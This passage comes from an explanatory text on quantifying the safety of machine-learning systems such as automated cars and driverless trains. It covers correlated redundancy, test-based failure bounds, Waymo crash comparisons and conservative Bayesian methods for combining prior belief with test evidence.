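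Suppose the imaginary car gets a second camera network, also with a failure probability of 0.001. The product rule, which assumes independent failures, gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ that both networks miss the same sign. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, that probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the second network catches only about 40% of the signs the first one misses.

Reliability engineers make a similar correction for hardware, using a common-cause factor often written β. This is the share of a component's failures whose cause affects all the redundant components, such as the loss of a shared power supply. With a β of 1%, adding a second component can reduce failures by at most a factor of 100, however reliable it is otherwise. The correlation ρ has nearly the same effect.

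Dividing the approximation by p² gives c ≈ 1 + ρ/p, which indicates how large Mobileye's c could be. With p = 10⁻⁵ and full independence, the bound 6cp² is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. A correlation of 0.01 raises c to about 1,000 and the bound to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times the target.

Gottschalk and colleagues used small networks, and they caution that their findings don't apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar. When they gave five networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, the average correlation fell to about 0.25, so different sensors probably do help. Proving this is harder, because redundancy brings its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as p, and they calculate that demonstrating such a low correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Mobileye therefore has to justify its saving in test hours with the physical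 argument.

Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, reaches a similar conclusion from decades of research on redundant software. He considers diverse sensors and separate safety monitors essential. He accepts treating random hardware faults as independent, but not systematic failures, because nobody knows how much the situations that trigger them overlap between subsystems.

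Shared errors also matter when a developer relies on one language model to catch another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

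Voting among models has brought mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

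### From a 4% error rate to a driverless train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use an image classifier's error rate to calculate a hazard rate for driverless freight trains. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They adopt a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to safety integrity level 3.

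Gleirscher and colleagues' design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. They conclude from published results that no current channel has an error rate below 2%, and they use 4% in their example.

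| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed | 0.04 |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard, with two obstacles or degraded images a day | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would have a hazard rate of 0.0016 × 2/24, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is more than a thousand times the target. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, an error that does not affect the final figure.) Nearly all of the safety therefore comes from multiplying the modules' failure rates together.

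Gleirscher and colleagues give reasons for assuming independence and propose a way to test it. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. Fog, snow and sandstorms can blind all the cameras at once, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. Their statistical test checks whether the two channels of a module base their decisions on the same pixels. If it finds a dependence, engineers have to retrain or redesign the network.

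The pixel test is a sensible way to find obvious dependence, but it can't support a figure as low as 10⁻⁹. Two channels may use different parts of an image and still both miss a dark object at night. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, a module would miss 2.1% of obstacles instead of 0.16%. The hazard rate would then be 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, above the target even if the three modules were fully independent.

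Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults. They propose certification under UL 4600 instead, which lets a safety case include failures caused by imperfect learning. That would make the argument admissible, but the target allows very few shared errors. With two obstacles a day, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the system to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If all six channels fail to detect a kind of obstacle that accounts for more than one in 830,000, the train does not meet its target.

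## Upper bounds from testing

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run the whole system on inputs like those it will receive in use and count how often it fails. Engineers then don't have to assume how often its components' errors coincide, because any coinciding errors affect the test results. The tests give an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated level of statistical confidence.

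### Tests without a failure

Suppose the imaginary car drives past n stop signs and its camera network detects all of them. If the network misses each sign with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers can claim with confidence c that the failure probability is below p once that chance is small enough:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

For small p this takes about −ln(1 − c)/p tests. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, a claim at 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests, and n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. To show a miss rate below one in a thousand, the car has to pass 2,995 signs without a miss. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives the roughly 4,600 demands in the standard example from Bishop and colleagues. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while a bound ten times lower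 takes ten times as many.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, applied this formula to automated cars by treating every mile as a test. Their benchmark was the US death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles:

3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Human driving has since become slightly deadlier, so at the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance falls to about 250 million miles. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles, 3.9 million for the 2013 human rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for that of reported crashes.

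Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes use only 50% confidence for components. At that level the required distance falls from 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would pass the test half the time.

### When failures occur

A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A car with half the human death rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 250 million miles, and would get through without any only 22% of the time. If k failures occur in n tests, engineers can use the exact binomial bound. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 1 − c:

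Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, summed over i = 0 to k

For k = 0 this reduces to the previous formula. At 95% confidence it gives roughly the following requirements.

| Failures during the test | Signs needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4,740 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6,290 | 525 million |
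| 3 | 7,750 | 646 million |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1.4 billion |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 signs, see one miss and extend the test to 4,740. A network that misses exactly one sign in a thousand passes the original test 5% of the time and the extended one another 2.6% of the time. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, which is more than the 5% that a claim of 95% confidence allows, and each further extension would raise it further.

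Showing that a car is clearly better than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving an improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the death rate were only 5% lower, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. They conclude that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone.

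These totals depend heavily on how much safer the car is. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers in 2024 would cause about 1.3 deaths on average in 525 million miles, which is about a twentieth of the 11 billion miles. It would have an 87% chance of staying within the two deaths that the table allows.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Pai uses another bound to decide how many images his aircraft's sign detector needs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a rate measured on n independent samples lies further than ε from the true rate:

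P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the miss rate of 0.1 that he requires in testing and the 0.124 that he allows in the long run. He accepts a larger error with a probability of 0.001. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 images

The inequality holds for any measurement with known limits, whatever its distribution, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the detector outlines the sign. This generality has no benefit when each result is just a hit or a miss. The number of misses among independent images is binomial whatever the images look like, so the exact bound applies just as widely.

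The inequality's generality also increases the number of images required, because the inequality allows for the largest possible random variation, which occurs when half the images are misses. Pai acknowledges that 26,393 is a pessimistic figure and that a normal approximation would give a smaller one. At a miss rate near 0.1, the approximation gives about 6,800 images for the same precision.

For rare failures, the inequality requires a prohibitive amount of testing. Its one-sided version requires 1.5 million signs, instead of 2,995, to show a miss rate below one in a thousand from a run with no misses. To show a death rate below that of human drivers, it requires about 10¹⁶ miles, or some 3,000 years of all driving in the United States.

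Pai chooses 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of his safety target, but the two numbers need not be related, because 0.001 sets the statistical confidence and the target is a failure probability.

A simpler test would address the requirement that matters for safety, fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. If the twelve-image decision never failed in about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign, that would support the requirement at 95% confidence. Support at 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500 approaches without a failure. Collecting 26,393 independent images would take a similar number of approaches, because successive video images aren't independent.

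### Rates too low to demonstrate

Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once shortens this, but even the fleet of 1,000 airplanes in the earlier example flies only 90 million hours in its service life. If the failure condition never occurred in that time, the upper bound would still be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, 33 times the limit.

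Two papers drew the general conclusion in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the usual statistical methods and found that all of them required impractical amounts of testing. These methods included reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for redundant software, which relies on the problematic assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

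Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the required levels of reliability are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating them is more often the obstacle than achieving them. This helps explain the record of airliners, whose software may well be as reliable as the FAA's limits require even though nobody could have shown it by testing before the first flight.

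Testing can still support less extreme claims. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ per demand takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, which an automated test rig can manage. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". The same arithmetic applies to learned components and conventional software. Only more testing or other evidence, such as strong prior belief in the design, can change the result.

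### What the bound takes for granted

The test inputs have to follow the operational profile, as the example of the city and the town showed, and the tests have to be independent. Suppose the 2,995 signs are 100 signs that the car passes about thirty times each in similar light. If the network's answer depends only on the sign, the engineers have run only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also assume independence for miles driven by automated cars. They accept this as a workable approximation in many cases but acknowledge that failures in successive miles may be related.

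Reviewers must also notice every failure. If they recognise only 80% of the misses, a run of 2,995 signs with no recorded miss supports a bound of 0.00125 instead of 0.001. The problem is much worse if they rely on a log of the signs that the camera detected, because missed signs never enter the log and any network would have a perfect record.

The fourth assumption is that the system stays the same, but developers keep improving their software. If they retrain the network after 2,000 signs, the next 995 test a different network. An undated essay on the blog Driverless Future objects that the usual calculation ignores the fixes that follow failures. After a crash, the developer can correct the fault in every car at once, so each failure tends to lower the future failure rate. On this view, including old miles overstates the current car's failure rate.

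That is reassuring only if every update is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve overall while some updates make it less reliable, which is especially likely with learned components. They suggest that a constant failure rate might still be a fair approximation in one case, where a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most dangerous errors and largely determines how often the whole car fails. Otherwise the developer needs new tests of the latest version or a separate argument that the update did no harm.

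### Falling takeover rates

During road tests, a safety driver sits in the car and takes control when something goes wrong. These takeovers, which the industry calls disengagements, are much more common than crashes, and companies testing in California have to report them. Extrapolating their decline may not reliably predict when the car will be safe enough to drive alone.

The extrapolation itself can work well. In an earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and found that the models, with some correction for past errors, were a powerful tool for forecasting takeovers by human drivers. They recommend using such forecasts to plan road tests but reject them as evidence of safety.

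Their main reason is that a takeover depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, perhaps because the ride is uncomfortable or they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. They also overlook dangerous situations that happen to end well. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may catch a smaller share of its dangerous errors.

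Suppose the car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles throughout the test, and the driver catches 90% of these errors at first but only 60% later. Recorded takeovers then drop by a third, although the car has not improved. A company that regulators judged by its takeovers could cause such a drop on purpose by telling drivers to intervene less.

Updates are a problem here too. A safety decision concerns the newest version, for which the model has little or no failure data. If the last update made the car more dangerous, the forecast will not reflect it until failures occur sooner than expected. Zhao and colleagues leave open the possibility that cleaned-up records of dangerous situations could one day contribute to an assessor's prior belief, but someone would first have to show that the models' predictions at very high confidence are usually correct.

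### What robotaxi fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
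|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use exact Poisson limits, the equivalent of the binomial bound for events per mile, and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate. Sampling error can't explain any of the three reductions. The result for serious injuries is informative even with only three crashes, because the expected number is much higher.

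The same calculation shows that some single-city results are weak evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding them all. In Atlanta, the expected number is 1.9, and the same fleet would have a 15% chance of avoiding them all.

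Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for statistical significance. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just under the national rate of 1.2 deaths. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.75, and three would raise it to 2.9. The fleet has therefore driven the distance that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but it could pass only if it had no fatal crashes.

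Even that comparison mixes units. Driverless Future argues that analysts should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which lowers the human rate for 2015 to 1.03 per 100 million miles. Waymo describes a correction that raises the human rate. The 5.9 million crashes reported to US police in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should compare that count with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make its fleet look almost twice as bad.

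Driverless Future also suggests that a car that is much better at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones, so nobody has to wait for enough deaths to measure the death rate directly. This is plausible, and the result for serious injuries supports it. But the size of the benefit for one kind of crash doesn't reliably predict the size for another. Waymo's fleet had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer when one vehicle ran into the back of another. A large reduction in minor crashes therefore makes it reasonable to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't supply an upper bound on the death rate.

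The human side of the comparison is also open to objections. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The baseline also includes drunk drivers and old cars. To address the objection about old cars, Waymo cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models.

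An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Sampling error would put that 68% reduction between about 60% and 76%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for injury crashes in the table. Most of the gap must therefore come from which crashes, places, periods and human drivers the analysts compared. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin departed from the overall pattern. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

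The results also apply only to the conditions in which the fleet drove. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Within those limits the evidence is strong, but it doesn't extend to winter in the northern town.

Waymo also pools all its software versions, arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power. Its own figures allow a partial check. At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which also corresponds to three crashes. Unless Waymo has reclassified some cases since, it added none in the next six months and 100 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about twenty. Those six months alone support a reduction of at least 85% at 95% confidence.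 However, Waymo can classify a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and it lists crashes without one as unknown. If two serious crashes were missed, the reduction supported for the whole period would fall from at least 85% to at least 80%.

Kalra and Paddock's distances now look more achievable, since the fleet, at its pace in early 2026, covers 250 million miles in about fifteen months. But the fleet covers those miles while carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock asked whether test drives could demonstrate safety before release. For deaths, they still can't. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new software version is ready, then uses the crash statistics to check that process. The statistics describe the complete service, including the remote staff who advise cars in difficult situations, so they don't provide a failure probability for any one learned component.

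## Combining test results with prior belief

Engineers learn something about a car before its first road test by reviewing the design, checking the parts and running simulations. The upper bounds from testing leave out this knowledge. Bayesian inference includes it through a prior, a probability distribution that represents belief about the failure probability before the test results are known.

### Updating a belief

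Suppose the stop-sign network can have only two miss rates, one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and an engineer is 90% sure of the lower one. The car then passes 2,995 signs without a miss. The better network would do this with a probability of 0.74, the worse one with a probability of 0.05. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what happened, then scales the products so that they add up to 1:

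0.9 × 0.74 / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.993

The engineer can now be 99.3% sure that the network has the lower miss rate. A colleague who was 10% sure before the same test would be only 62% sure after it.

These results are called posterior probabilities. Unlike statistical confidence, a posterior probability is directly about this network, but it depends on the prior as well as the test.

In reality the miss rate x can be any number between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve. After k misses in n signs, the posterior at each x is proportional to

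prior(x) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When a test records many misses, the likelihood peaks sharply near the observed miss rate, k/n, and the shape of the prior hardly matters. When it records none, the likelihood is highest at a miss rate of zero and falls off gradually as the rate increases. The result then rules out high miss rates but barely distinguishes between low ones, so the estimate depends largely on the prior.

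### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

An assessor with no opinion about the miss rate might treat every rate as equally likely. With this uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate is below p after n tests with no misses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the formula from the previous section with one extra test, so 2,994 signs without a miss now give the same confidence as 2,995 did there.

The uniform prior is very pessimistic, although it looks neutral. It implies that the network will miss half of all signs on average, with only a 0.1% chance that the miss rate is below one in a thousand. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) and puts more weight near 0 and 1. It raises that chance to 2%, and about 1,920 signs without a miss are then enough.

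The difference shrinks as failures accumulate. For a claim about deaths per mile at 95% confidence, the uniform prior requires 56% more miles than the Jeffreys prior if nobody has died. In Zhao and colleagues' calculations, the gap is 21% after one death and about 1% after 43.

### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Few assessors could defend either curve in detail. Zhao and colleagues argue that making people state a complete prior adds assumptions they can't justify, which is dangerous when there are few failures to correct them. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below this goal". The result is the lowest posterior probability given by any prior that fits this statement.

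For a test without failures, the worst prior is easy to find. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior belief that the system meets it, and p the larger failure probability that the assessor wants to rule out. A pessimist places all of θ exactly at ε, because a system that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, because a system that only just violates the claim is the most likely of the bad ones to get through. Nothing goes in between, since that would support the claim. Bayes' rule then gives

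P(claim is true) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach a posterior probability of c, the test therefore has to last for about

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The engineer with two possible miss rates was using a prior of this kind. An engineer who is 90% confident before testing that the system meets a goal of one miss in 10,000 signs needs about 830 signs without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. If the engineer's initial confidence is only 10%, the same conclusion requires about 5,700 signs without a miss.

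Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that an automated car is at least as safe as human drivers, using the same 2013 death rate as Kalra and Paddock. The goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The rows for 10% and 90% show their results, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Prior belief that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% |
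|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is close to the distance in the 50% row. A strong prior belief cuts that distance to a quarter, and a weak one nearly doubles it. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure that the goal is met needs no road test. Lowering the belief from 90% to 80% doubles the distance, yet few people could justify choosing one of these beliefs over the other from evidence.

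No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, ε. An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is no higher than ε hasn't specified how far below ε it is. The rate might be exactly ε, and a prior that puts all its probability at or above ε gives any stricter claim a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Claims slightly weaker than the goal also require a great deal of driving. To show a death rate within 10% of the goal, the method requires about 69 billion miles even when the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal, compared with 25 billion for the classical bound.

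### What one death costs

Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and then someone dies. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that blames bad luck, keeps its prior belief and asks to continue testing. By their formula, the company would need to drive about 1.5 billion more miles without a second death, for a total of about 1.56 billion. The exact binomial bound would require a total of 435 million.

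One death adds so many miles to the required total because it changes the worst-case prior. That prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, since a car that safe would almost never kill anyone and a death is therefore the strongest evidence against it. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, reasoning that even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. The floor makes no difference while the record is clean. After one death, however, the choice of floor can change the required total by hundreds of millions of miles, although nobody can measure the floor precisely. Raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the total to about 920 million miles, and without any floor the posterior probability of the good case would stay at zero however far the car drove.

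After a death, the company may also want to fix the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the earlier version of the study, that a redesign could make the data collected before it obsolete.

### A new version or a new city

Software updates raise the same problem even when no one has died. Suppose version A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, and the company then switches to B, which could be new software or the same car in another city. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a second partial belief, the probability that B is no worse than A. If the assessor is certain, the old miles count in full and B needs none of its own. B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles if the probability is 99%, and about 170 million if it is 80%.

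That last figure is surprisingly high, because testing B from scratch with 90% belief in the goal would take only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor in their calculation holds the 90% belief only about A. For B, the assessor has the weaker belief that it is no worse than A. Beyond some point, each extra mile driven with A also increases the miles that B needs, because an extremely long clean record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, and the safer A is, the more room there is for B to be worse.

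*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds a direct belief about the new conditions. In its example, a car stays in one city and moves from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ per traffic scenario in each season, and 90% sure that it is no higher in summer, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The figure of 120 is approximate, because the paper reports a posterior probability of 84.4% for 200 summer scenarios with no winter evidence, while the failure-free formula gives 82.7%.

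The step from "9% instead of 14%" to "90% sure" is also a judgement. Fewer difficult scenarios make summer safer only if the car has no weakness specific to summer, such as failing to detect a stop sign with low sun behind it.

### Where the 90% comes from

The example's goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile is extremely strict. At 25 miles an hour, it equals 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which is not far from the aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. Being 90% sure of meeting the goal before any public road test takes strong evidence, for which Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources.

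Zhao and colleagues' main hope is a safety monitor, a subsystem that stops the car when the learned components go wrong and may be simple enough for conventional verification. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, doubt that this is enough for a car on public roads. Dangerous situations can be subtle to detect and hard to resolve, and nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular car it protects. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the second point, since each update to the learned components changes the errors that the monitor has to catch. Verifying that the monitor brakes whenever it detects a pedestrian in the car's path doesn't show that it detects every pedestrian.

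The history of similar systems could show how often systems that passed the same checks turned out to be as safe as their developers believed. To support a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a perfect record would have to include at least 29 systems. Someone would also have to know that each system met the goal, which takes about 27 billion fatality-free miles per system to establish by testing alone. No such record exists for automated cars.

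Some conventional systems have turned out to be much less reliable than expected. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, call for data on how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. Until someone collects that data, the 90% figure is mostly an educated guess.

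The third source is simulation. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by the time Zhao and colleagues wrote. If a developer started from a uniform prior and simulated 10 billion miles without a death, the posterior probability that the car meets the goal would be 66%. Reaching 90% would take 21 billion miles. Both figures assume that simulated miles are as informative as real ones.

In an example from the 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the decision maker has verification results, laboratory tests and extensive simulation, but is only 80% sure that the accident rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which is roughly human level. This bound is about 150 times weaker than the engineering goal that Zhao and colleagues assume. If it were the goal, the conservative method could not support a claim of human-level safety however many kilometres were driven, because the claim would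 be stricter than the goal.

Even a justified 90% leaves a 10% chance of something worse, and that chance can dominate the risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a newly certified airliner. If 90% of new models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but 10% turn out to have 10⁻², a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Making the good models a thousand times safer would not noticeably change this sum. Accident-free experience lowers it slowly. In the 2024 paper by Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 80% sure that the failure probability is 10⁻⁵ has to see about 1,000 demands without an accident before the worst-case risk on the next demand falls to 10⁻⁴.

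### Extending operation step by step

A modest prior can still justify a short period of operation and, if that goes well, a longer one. Bishop and colleagues (2022) therefore ask how long a system can continue before the probability of a mishap exceeds an accepted limit, a period they call the confidence horizon. In the simplest version, the assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults, and the method makes worst-case assumptions about everything else. The horizon is then a fixed multiple of the operation completed so far.

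| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior belief in no dangerous faults needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If an assessor starts out 92% sure that a system is safe, two months without a mishap justify expecting another ten, provided the fleet stays the same size. For a forecast a hundred times longer than the record, the assessor has to start out about 95% sure, so the record adds almost nothing.

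A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years in a restricted area such as a mine, and their record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the record covers only ten months. If it starts by adding three a month for the first year, the period covered never falls below about fifteen months. The company can use this calculation to choose a growth rate that keeps the risk within the limit.

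The simple version suits a machine with a narrow task. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much belief that a car for public roads is free of dangerous faults, so they use the simple version only as an approximation for the first test vehicles. With the 80% belief from their example and a required 90% chance of no mishap, a developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months would then justify running nine cars for about four more months. This schedule assumes that the cars don't change and that nothing goes wrong.

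The worst prior for such a forecast differs from the worst prior for an upper bound. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the forecast's worst prior for any number of stated beliefs, with or without past failures. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for a different question makes the result too optimistic.

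### Dependent test runs

All these calculations treat test runs as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that independence holds. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another, and the assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster.

A small doubt about whether test results are linked can make further good results lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the stop-sign network meets its goal of one miss in 10,000, but leaves a 1% chance that its results are linked. In the worst case, the linked network has a miss rate of one in a thousand and either detects every sign in the test or misses every one. It would then pass a test of any length with a probability of 0.999. The posterior probability that the miss rate is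 below one in a thousand rises to 98% after about 4,500 signs without a miss, but falls to 82% by 30,000 and below 40% by 50,000.

A network that barely met its goal would have missed about five of the 50,000 signs, so a perfect record is somewhat suspicious. Perhaps all the signs were easy, or the log didn't record misses. The network could also be far better than its goal, but the assessor hasn't stated any belief that would support this explanation.

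A few failures can therefore help. If the network misses one sign and detects the next, its results can't all be linked, and further correct detections can eventually bring the posterior probability close to 1. Belief in perfection also helps, though nobody can seriously claim perfection for a neural network that classifies camera images. For a simple reactor protection system that may have no faults, clean tests never lower the posterior probability, but doubt about independence still limits it. With 70% belief in perfection and a 10% chance of clustering, the posterior probability can't exceed 87.5%.

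Allowing for even a small chance that test results are not independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system with a goal of 10⁻⁵ passes 100,000 tests. The 99% bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor assumes independence, but 0.1 if the assessor allows a 0.35% chance of clustering. They also find cases in which assuming independence does little harm, so an assessor has to check each case.

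### Coarse failure records

Missing detail in the records can also make a conservative calculation too optimistic, as Salako and Muhammad showed in August 2026. They consider a monitor that decides whether the car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed.

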